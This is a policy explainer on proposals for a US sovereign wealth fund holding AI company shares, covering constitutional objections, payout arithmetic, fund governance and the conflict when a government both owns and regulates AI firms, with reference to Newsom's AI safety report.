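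The idea came from the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. They did not want the public to hold a controlling interest, and they conceded that investment in AI would probably fall because new investors would own less of each company.

#### When a court might call it a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a court applied that rule to Sanders's tax, the government would owe the owners the market value of what it took, up to $7 trillion.

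*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that calling the transfer a tax doesn't stop it from being a taking, because otherwise the government could seize half of someone's house and call that a tax. The post cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept cable equipment on a small part of her roof. By that reasoning, a 5% transfer could also be a taking.

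Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the government regularly takes property through taxes without paying for it. They add that a company would issue new shares, so existing shareholders would keep theirs, though those shares would be worth less. Their best precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that made oyster packers hand over a tenth of their empty shells to rebuild the state's oyster beds.

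A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), is much less helpful to them. The Court ruled that the federal government had taken property when it required raisin growers to give up part of their crop, 47% in one year. It distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had belonged to Maryland, while the growers had produced the raisins. Sanders calls AI "a public resource" in his bill, which might help him argue that AI is more like the oysters. But even if the public has some claim to the training data, that would not mean the public owned the companies.

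Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the hardest question is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, as dollars are. A demand for money is usually a tax, while a demand for a particular piece of property looks more like a taking. Investors treat listed shares almost as cash, but the courts have not decided whether that is enough to make a demand for them a tax. A demand for shares in a private company would be harder to defend because those shares have no market price.

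Congress could lower the risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in cash or shares. Maryland's law also allowed payment in money. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Court accepted that a government can seize property to collect a tax debt, but held that it cannot keep more than it is owed. A tax set in dollars would fix the amount owed, whereas Sanders's proposal starts with half of the company. Companies with plenty of cash might keep their shares, though, and the fund would then have to buy shares with the money.

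#### When it might be an unapportioned direct tax

Opponents could also argue, as Turley does about a wealth tax, that the stock tax is a direct tax that Congress must apportion among the states. Sanders tries to avoid this objection by calling the stock tax an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". An excise is a tax on doing something, such as selling gasoline, and Congress does not have to apportion it. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations, based on each company's income, as an excise on doing business in corporate form.

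Sanders's tax would instead depend on the amount of stock, so one company could owe shares worth $1 billion while another with the same AI revenue owed shares worth $100 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that their tax would probably have the economic effect of a property tax, though they consider the scope of the apportionment rule "far from certain". The tax has a plausible defense on this point, but Congress would take a large legal risk by promising the money before the courts rule.

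### Altman's annual levy

Sam Altman proposed a different stock tax in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He wanted companies above a certain valuation to give a national fund 2.5% of their market value every year in shares. He also proposed a 2.5% tax on private land, payable in cash. He predicted that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year from the two taxes within a decade.

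If it applied only to today's AI companies, the levy would bring in $350 billion of stock in its first year. That matches Sanders's yearly payout, because 2.5% of the industry equals 5% of half of it. But Altman's fund would receive shares, which someone would have to sell to raise money to spend.

If companies issued new shares equal to 2.5% of their existing stock each year and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 28. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a one-time tax for this reason. If the fund passed the shares on to citizens who sold them, its stake would not grow.

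An annual levy would collect more from companies that became valuable later, and Congress would not have to rely on a single year's prices. Compared with Sanders's tax, it would be easier to defend against a takings claim because the amount owed is first set in dollars, but harder to distinguish from a property tax because it is a yearly charge on market value.

OpenAI's 2026 plan for a Public Wealth Fund contains no such levy, as Noema notes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which is about what Altman's levy would have collected in two years.

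### Donated shares

OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government would need no cash, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary and reported that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

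The payouts would be small unless the biggest technology companies joined. At valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, a 5% stake in each would be worth about $91 billion in total. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $4.5 billion, or $13 per person.

A company that gives shares willingly cannot call the transfer a taking. But WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the legal authority for such a transfer was unclear. Directors also have duties to shareholders, who could sue over a $42.5 billion gift unless the company could explain what it gained.

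The donors probably expect to gain something. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, warn that the current administration or a later one could undo a voluntary contract without asking the public. Congress could reduce that risk by putting donated shares into a fund with rules set by law.

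### Shares in return for federal support

The government can get shares without a new tax, as its deal with Intel shows. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million new shares, or 9.9% of the chipmaker. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military.

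The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80. At the market price, its stake was initially worth about $10.7 billion. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. Taxpayers got an investment in return for money they would otherwise have given away, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who were left with a smaller percentage of the company.

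This would be hard to repeat across the AI industry. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 federal investments in companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion, or about 0.2% of the AI industry's $14 trillion value. To get 5% of the industry at market prices, the government would have to offer $700 billion in grants or other support, and the richest companies have little need for its money.

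The government could offer something other than money in exchange for shares, such as faster permits or lighter regulation, but the deal would then look more like pressure. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, such deals are also open to legal objections but are "less obviously unconstitutional" than Sanders's tax.

People who object may also struggle to get a court to hear them. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of its stock. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would probably have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, which had accepted the deal.

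Schena also points out that income from the government's current shareholdings has no set purpose. Congress would need to pass a law before any of it went to displaced workers.

### What the payout could do for displaced workers

If the fund replaced 90% of lost wages, as Newsom says Denmark does, it would pay $63,000 a year to an office worker who had earned $70,000.

The $35 billion payout from a 5% stake could support about 556,000 such workers at a time. A 10% stake could support 1.1 million, and Sanders's 50% stake could support 5.6 million, but in each case nobody else would receive anything. If the $35 billion were divided equally among everyone in the country, each person would get $103, including a worker who had lost a $70,000 salary.

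Giella reported in December that employers had cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January through November 2026. Supporting that many people for a year would cost about $9 billion, which a 5% stake could easily cover. If AI displaced five million workers, supporting them would cost $315 billion a year, nine times what the stake would pay. A fund of the size that companies have discussed could therefore pay for support at today's pace of job losses, but not in the upheaval that Newsom uses to justify the fund.

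### How Alaska and Norway set their payouts

Alaska put a share of its oil revenue into a permanent fund under a 1976 constitutional amendment. Norway built a much larger fund from its oil and gas revenue. Both invested income from a resource they controlled in a broad mix of assets, so their savings came to depend less on one industry. A fund that held only AI shares would instead concentrate public savings in one industry.

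They are also far richer for their size than any American AI fund would be:

| Fund | Approximate value | Value per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | More than $2 trillion | More than $350,000 |
| Alaska | $91 billion | $123,000 |
| Sanders's AI fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 |
| A 5% stake in AI companies | $700 billion | $2,100 |

Each year, Alaska's government can withdraw 5% of the fund's five-year average value. Most of that money now supports the state budget, and legislators decide each year how much to pay residents. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and $1,312 in 2023. Schena puts the 2026 payment at $1,200. An older formula that linked dividends to the fund's income is still in state law and would produce much larger checks, but legislators have stopped following it.

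Norway's government puts money from its fund into the national budget instead of sending people checks. It aims to spend an average of about 3% of the fund a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. At 3%, Sanders's fund would pay $210 billion a year, or $618 per person instead of $1,029. As Reason (2026) notes, Alaska is Sanders's only model for direct payments, and its experience suggests that those payments would compete with other spending every year.

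Both funds can sell investments to raise cash. Sanders's fund could not be forced to sell, so it would depend mainly on dividends. Large technology companies generally pay out less than 1% of their value a year. At an average dividend rate of 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, a tenth of the promised payout.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a fund could sell some of its shares or borrow against them. Borrowing would be a public version of the "lifestyle loan" that Newsom wants to end, and it works as long as the shares gain value faster than the debt grows.

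### If share prices fall

The $14 trillion estimate uses valuations from June 2026, some of which can change quickly. Anthropic's more than doubled between February and May. The estimate also requires a guess about how much of a company like Microsoft or Amazon is an AI business. The Bank of England has warned since October 2025 that AI companies' share prices look stretched.

When the last technology boom ended, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. It took until 2015 to recover. After a fall of that size, the payout from Sanders's fund would drop from $1,029 to about $226 per person, and a 5% stake would pay $23.

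How much the public lost would depend on how the fund got its shares. If companies had donated them, people would lose income they had come to expect. If the government had borrowed $700 billion to buy them, it would still owe the $700 billion, but its shares would be worth $154 billion.

Neither the U.S. Senate text's payout rule nor Alaska's can keep payments both stable and safe when the fund holds such volatile shares. The Senate text would calculate the 5% from the fund's average value over a single year, so checks would shrink soon after a crash. Alaska's five-year average would keep checks steady for longer, but after a 78% fall the fund would at first pay out more than a fifth of its remaining value a year.

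### Who gains from AI, and when

A fund that owned stock in AI companies would share in AI's benefits only if those companies made large profits. Suppose an employer replaces a $70,000 worker with $10,000 of software. If competition from cheaper Chinese models cuts the software's price to $1,000, the employer saves $69,000 and the developer makes very little. The worker still loses the job, but the fund has less money to pay out.

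Some of the profit could also go to companies in which the fund held no shares. OpenAI's proposal for a donation by AI developers would leave out Nvidia, which sells chips to many of them. Sanders would include Nvidia, but not necessarily the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, or the Dutch company ASML, which supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to electricity. Electricity transformed almost every industry, but much of the benefit went to the people and businesses that used it, and governments limited what many power companies could charge.

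Even if the profits arrive, they may come too late for the first workers who lose their jobs. AI companies could spend years putting their revenue into data centers while their customers cut staff. Share prices usually rise before profits do, so a fund that could sell shares might be able to help those workers early, while one that relied on dividends would have to wait. In a recession, share prices could fall as people lost their jobs, and the fund would shrink when more people needed it.

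### AI companies or the whole market

A fund that held shares in every listed company would avoid some of these problems. Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate that 2% of all stock listed on US exchanges would create a trillion-dollar fund. A fund that held only AI companies would need about 7% of each to reach the same size. Either version could pay $50 billion a year, or $147 per person.

Those figures imply a total stock market of about $50 trillion, with AI companies making up a little over a quarter of it. If AI shares fell by 78% and other prices did not change, a fund holding the whole market would lose about 22%. If AI shares tripled instead, the whole-market fund would grow by only 56%, while the AI fund would triple.

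Like the fund OpenAI proposed, the broader fund would share in what listed employers save by using AI. If Congress collected the shares through a tax, it would not have to define an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that courts are more likely to find a taking when the government singles out a particular owner or property. A 2% tax on every listed company might therefore be easier to defend in court than a 50% tax on one industry. However, far more companies would have to give up shares, including many that have gained nothing from AI.

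Newsom's phrase "the new economy" could describe either kind of fund. A fund that holds the whole market is probably better if the main purpose is to support displaced workers, because people who have lost their income cannot wait years for share prices to recover.

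## Who would control the government's shares

Most shares carry votes, so a government with a major stake in AI companies has to decide whether to use that stake to influence them. Sanders would, but Newsom has not said whether he would.

### Two kinds of shareholder

A passive fund holds shares for income and growth. It may vote at shareholder meetings, but it does not try to run the business and can sell its shares if it disagrees with management. An active fund uses its votes and board seats to change how a company behaves. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the commission in his bill would "block decisions that hurt the American people" and push for policies that help them.

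Half of the votes would give the commission only indirect control over AI releases, because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but do not vote on whether to release a model. Managers decide that under the board's supervision, so the power to stop a release would come mainly from the fund's board seats. If the fund's representatives held half the seats and voted together, they could block any board vote. But managers could still do what the board had already authorized, and they might release a model before the board next met.

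Corporate law would also limit the representatives, because it generally requires American directors to serve the company and all its shareholders, whoever nominated them. If the representatives held back a profitable model to protect the public, other shareholders could sue. They would have more freedom at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Nvidia and Microsoft are ordinary corporations, so Congress would probably have to change the directors' duties at those companies.

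A government can block some decisions with a much smaller stake. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of Volkswagen but has 20% of the votes, and major shareholder decisions need more than 80%. Congress could write a similar rule for a fund that owned a fifth of each AI company.

### Why supporters want control

Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. That is strong support for the stake Sanders proposes, but the survey question did not cover who should vote the shares.

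Wilkins and Tucker (2026), of the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, make the fullest argument for using the votes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" as a handful of companies remake work and public discussion. They fault the Trump administration for buying into companies with almost no public debate but defend public ownership itself. Their precedents include Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, where they think public stakes have limited the offshoring of jobs.

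Ownership could supplement ordinary regulation because a public representative on the board could object to any plan presented there, including one that posed dangers lawmakers hadn't foreseen. Directors may also learn of a plan long before regulators do. If a lab intended to hand most of its research to its own models, for example, the representative could raise the issue before the work began.

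Volkswagen's history gives this argument mixed support. Lower Saxony opposed plant closures in 2024, and the company agreed that December to keep its German factories open, though it still planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs. But the state also had two seats on the supervisory board while Volkswagen was selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators, including California's Air Resources Board, exposed the cheating in 2015 without owning shares in the company.

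### Why opponents distrust it

Anyone who supports public control of AI companies has to accept control by presidents they oppose. If Sanders's bill passed this year, Trump would nominate the first seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders gave him.

The commissioners' independence would also depend on whether a president could fire them. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies even though the law required a good reason. A president would have much more reason to want control of a commission with half the votes in the country's largest AI companies.

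Such a dispute arose at Alaska's oil fund in 2021, when the trustees, whom the governor appoints, dismissed the chief executive after a year of record returns. She called the dismissal retaliation for resisting larger withdrawals to pay dividends, and the governor denied any involvement.

Officials can also put pressure on a company without using votes. About two weeks before the government's deal to acquire Intel shares in August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job. The government is formally a passive owner, because it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In September, Nvidia, which needs federal licenses to sell advanced chips to China, invested $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part. Even if he is right, a company that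 needs federal licenses has an obvious reason to help a business that the government partly owns.

The government has much more formal control over U.S. Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. As a condition of the purchase, Trump obtained a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets him veto plans to close plants, transfer jobs abroad or move the headquarters from Pittsburgh. In September U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened a veto. Supporters of public control could cite this as a success for the workers, while opponents could answer that one politician overruled a business decision in a state where he wanted votes.

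These are two of about 30 deals, and Schena notes that various federal agencies completed them independently. No single law sets out when the government should vote its shares or sell them.

### When the regulator is also an owner

If the government owned part of OpenAI, it could lose money by ordering the company to withdraw a dangerous model. Officials who expect such a loss may wait for more evidence or settle for a promise from the company. For example, if withdrawing OpenAI's main model for three months cut the share price by 20%, shareholders would lose $170 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. The government would lose $8.5 billion of that with a 5% stake, or $85 billion with a 50% stake.

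Corporate tax already gives the government 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit, so it has a conflict of interest even without owning shares. The 5% stake OpenAI has reportedly discussed would add little to that conflict, raising the government's total claim to about 25 cents. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would nearly triple the claim, to about 60 cents, and make the conflict much larger.

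Ownership also makes the financial cost of strict regulation more visible. Share prices can fall within minutes of an announcement, while a fall in tax revenue takes months to appear and has many causes. If the fund paid dividends, voters would notice the losses too. Under Sanders's plan, for example, a 10% fall in AI shares would eventually cut the annual payment by about $103 per person.

Some effects work in the other direction. Customers of a suspended model might switch to a competitor that the fund also owned, which would offset part of the fund's loss. The government would also bear much of the cost if a dangerous model caused a disaster. A fund that held shares across the whole stock market would also have reason to be careful, because a cyberattack by an AI agent could hurt the banks and manufacturers in its portfolio.

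Some evidence suggests that governments regulate what they own less strictly. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. However, governments owned those facilities outright, and taxpayers would have paid any fines. The problem should be smaller when a government holds a minority stake in a profitable company.

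A closer case involves AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China on national security grounds. In August it allowed the sales, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 if the government got 25%. The government was now earning more from exports it had called a security risk. Officials also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the money may not have decided the matter.

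### Newsom's safety report

Newsom's plans for AI would create this conflict if he became president and carried out all of them. On 18 November 2026 he released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which his administration prepared with four outside experts. The announcement from the Governor of California lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to limit AI systems' role in designing their successors. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately, but only if the company refused to contain it, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article.

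Newsom presented the report in Washington as a model for the country. He asked Congress and Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Public ownership of AI companies is not in the governor's announcement or in the longer list of recommendations that CalMatters published. The report may discuss the idea, but it does not seem to be a main recommendation. The nearest item on the list is money for CalCompute, a planned public cloud that would give more people access to computing power for AI. The state would pay for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their safety auditors. Unlike a shareholder, the state would collect more money when it required more testing.

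The experts did take those auditors' financial conflicts seriously. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The report therefore recommends that California consider assigning the auditors itself. The same concern applies to a government that relies on the labs' dividends to pay for severance or child care.

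#### A state that depends on AI money

California owns no stake in AI companies, but its budget already depends on the industry it regulates. The state taxes employees when they receive or sell stock. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that Anthropic's stock market debut added roughly $1 billion to state revenue in November alone (Sisney (2026), in *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). In the same week that Newsom released his report, state analysts warned that the annual deficit could reach $35 billion by 2028–29 if the AI boom ended abruptly in 2027 (Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*).

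Newsom has asked for stricter rules despite this dependence. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2026, with more of the state's money at risk, he wants officials to be able to order a shutdown themselves.

Voters' fears probably explain part of the change. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56% said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of a candidate for Congress. This suggests that public opinion can outweigh a government's financial interest, at least while people are worried. But Newsom leaves office in January, so using the shutdown power and replacing lost revenue will fall to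 his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on the legislation.

### How Norway separates politics from its fund

Norway's finance ministry writes the investment rules for its oil fund, and a unit of the central bank chooses the investments. The rules bar the fund from holding more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, so it cannot control one. But it does use its votes, and in November 2025 it opposed Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk, worth up to $1 trillion, which the other shareholders approved anyway.

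The fund also excludes tobacco producers and makers of certain weapons on ethical grounds, and it can exclude other companies for conduct such as serious human rights abuses. A separate Council on Ethics investigates companies and makes recommendations to the central bank, which decides. The bank publishes its decisions, which makes it harder for a minister to punish a company quietly.

Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the fund's ethical rules could force it to sell its largest technology holdings, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, because of their work for Israel's government. In November 2025 Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. An American AI fund would face the same problem from the start, because selling a dangerous company's shares would end the fund's influence over that company, and selling its shares in several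 companies would defeat its purpose.

Norway also avoids most of the conflict between owning and regulating because its oil fund invests only abroad. The state's separate 67% stake in the energy company Equinor is a better comparison. The trade and industry ministry holds the shares, the energy ministry sets oil policy, and a specialized agency supervises safety. The United States could likewise keep an AI fund and an AI safety regulator in different departments. Both would still answer to the same president, but an official who wanted to protect the share price would at least have to overrule the people responsible for safety.

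### What each safeguard gives up

Congress could combine several of these arrangements, each of which has a cost:

| Safeguard | Objection it addresses | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nonvoting shares | Officials could use votes to pressure companies | A formal say in how companies use AI |
| Independent board with fixed terms | A president could appoint loyalists and dictate the fund's decisions | The ability to change the fund's policy quickly through an election |
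| Fixed payout rule | Politicians could drain the fund or raise payments before an election | Extra money during a sudden wave of layoffs |
| Small stake in each company | The government would earn too much to regulate strictly | Most of the income |
| Golden share without profits | The government would gain from light regulation | All of the income |

Nonvoting shares would not remove the conflict of interest, since they gain and lose value like any other shares. Officials could also still threaten a company with regulation or the loss of a contract, as Intel's experience suggests. An independent board would help only if the president could not fire its members at will.

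Basing the fund's payments on a five-year average could reduce the conflict a little. A 10% fall in share prices after a shutdown would then lower the next payment by only about 2%, so fewer voters would object to the shutdown. The government would still lose the same amount over time if prices did not recover.

Newsom has less need for voting shares than Sanders does, because his safety recommendations would give officials the legal power to stop a dangerous model. That power could also cover a private startup or a foreign developer whose shares the fund did not own. A passive fund with nonvoting shares would therefore fit the rest of his agenda. But he also wants a "major" stake, and a larger stake would mean the government lost more money each time it enforced his safety rules.
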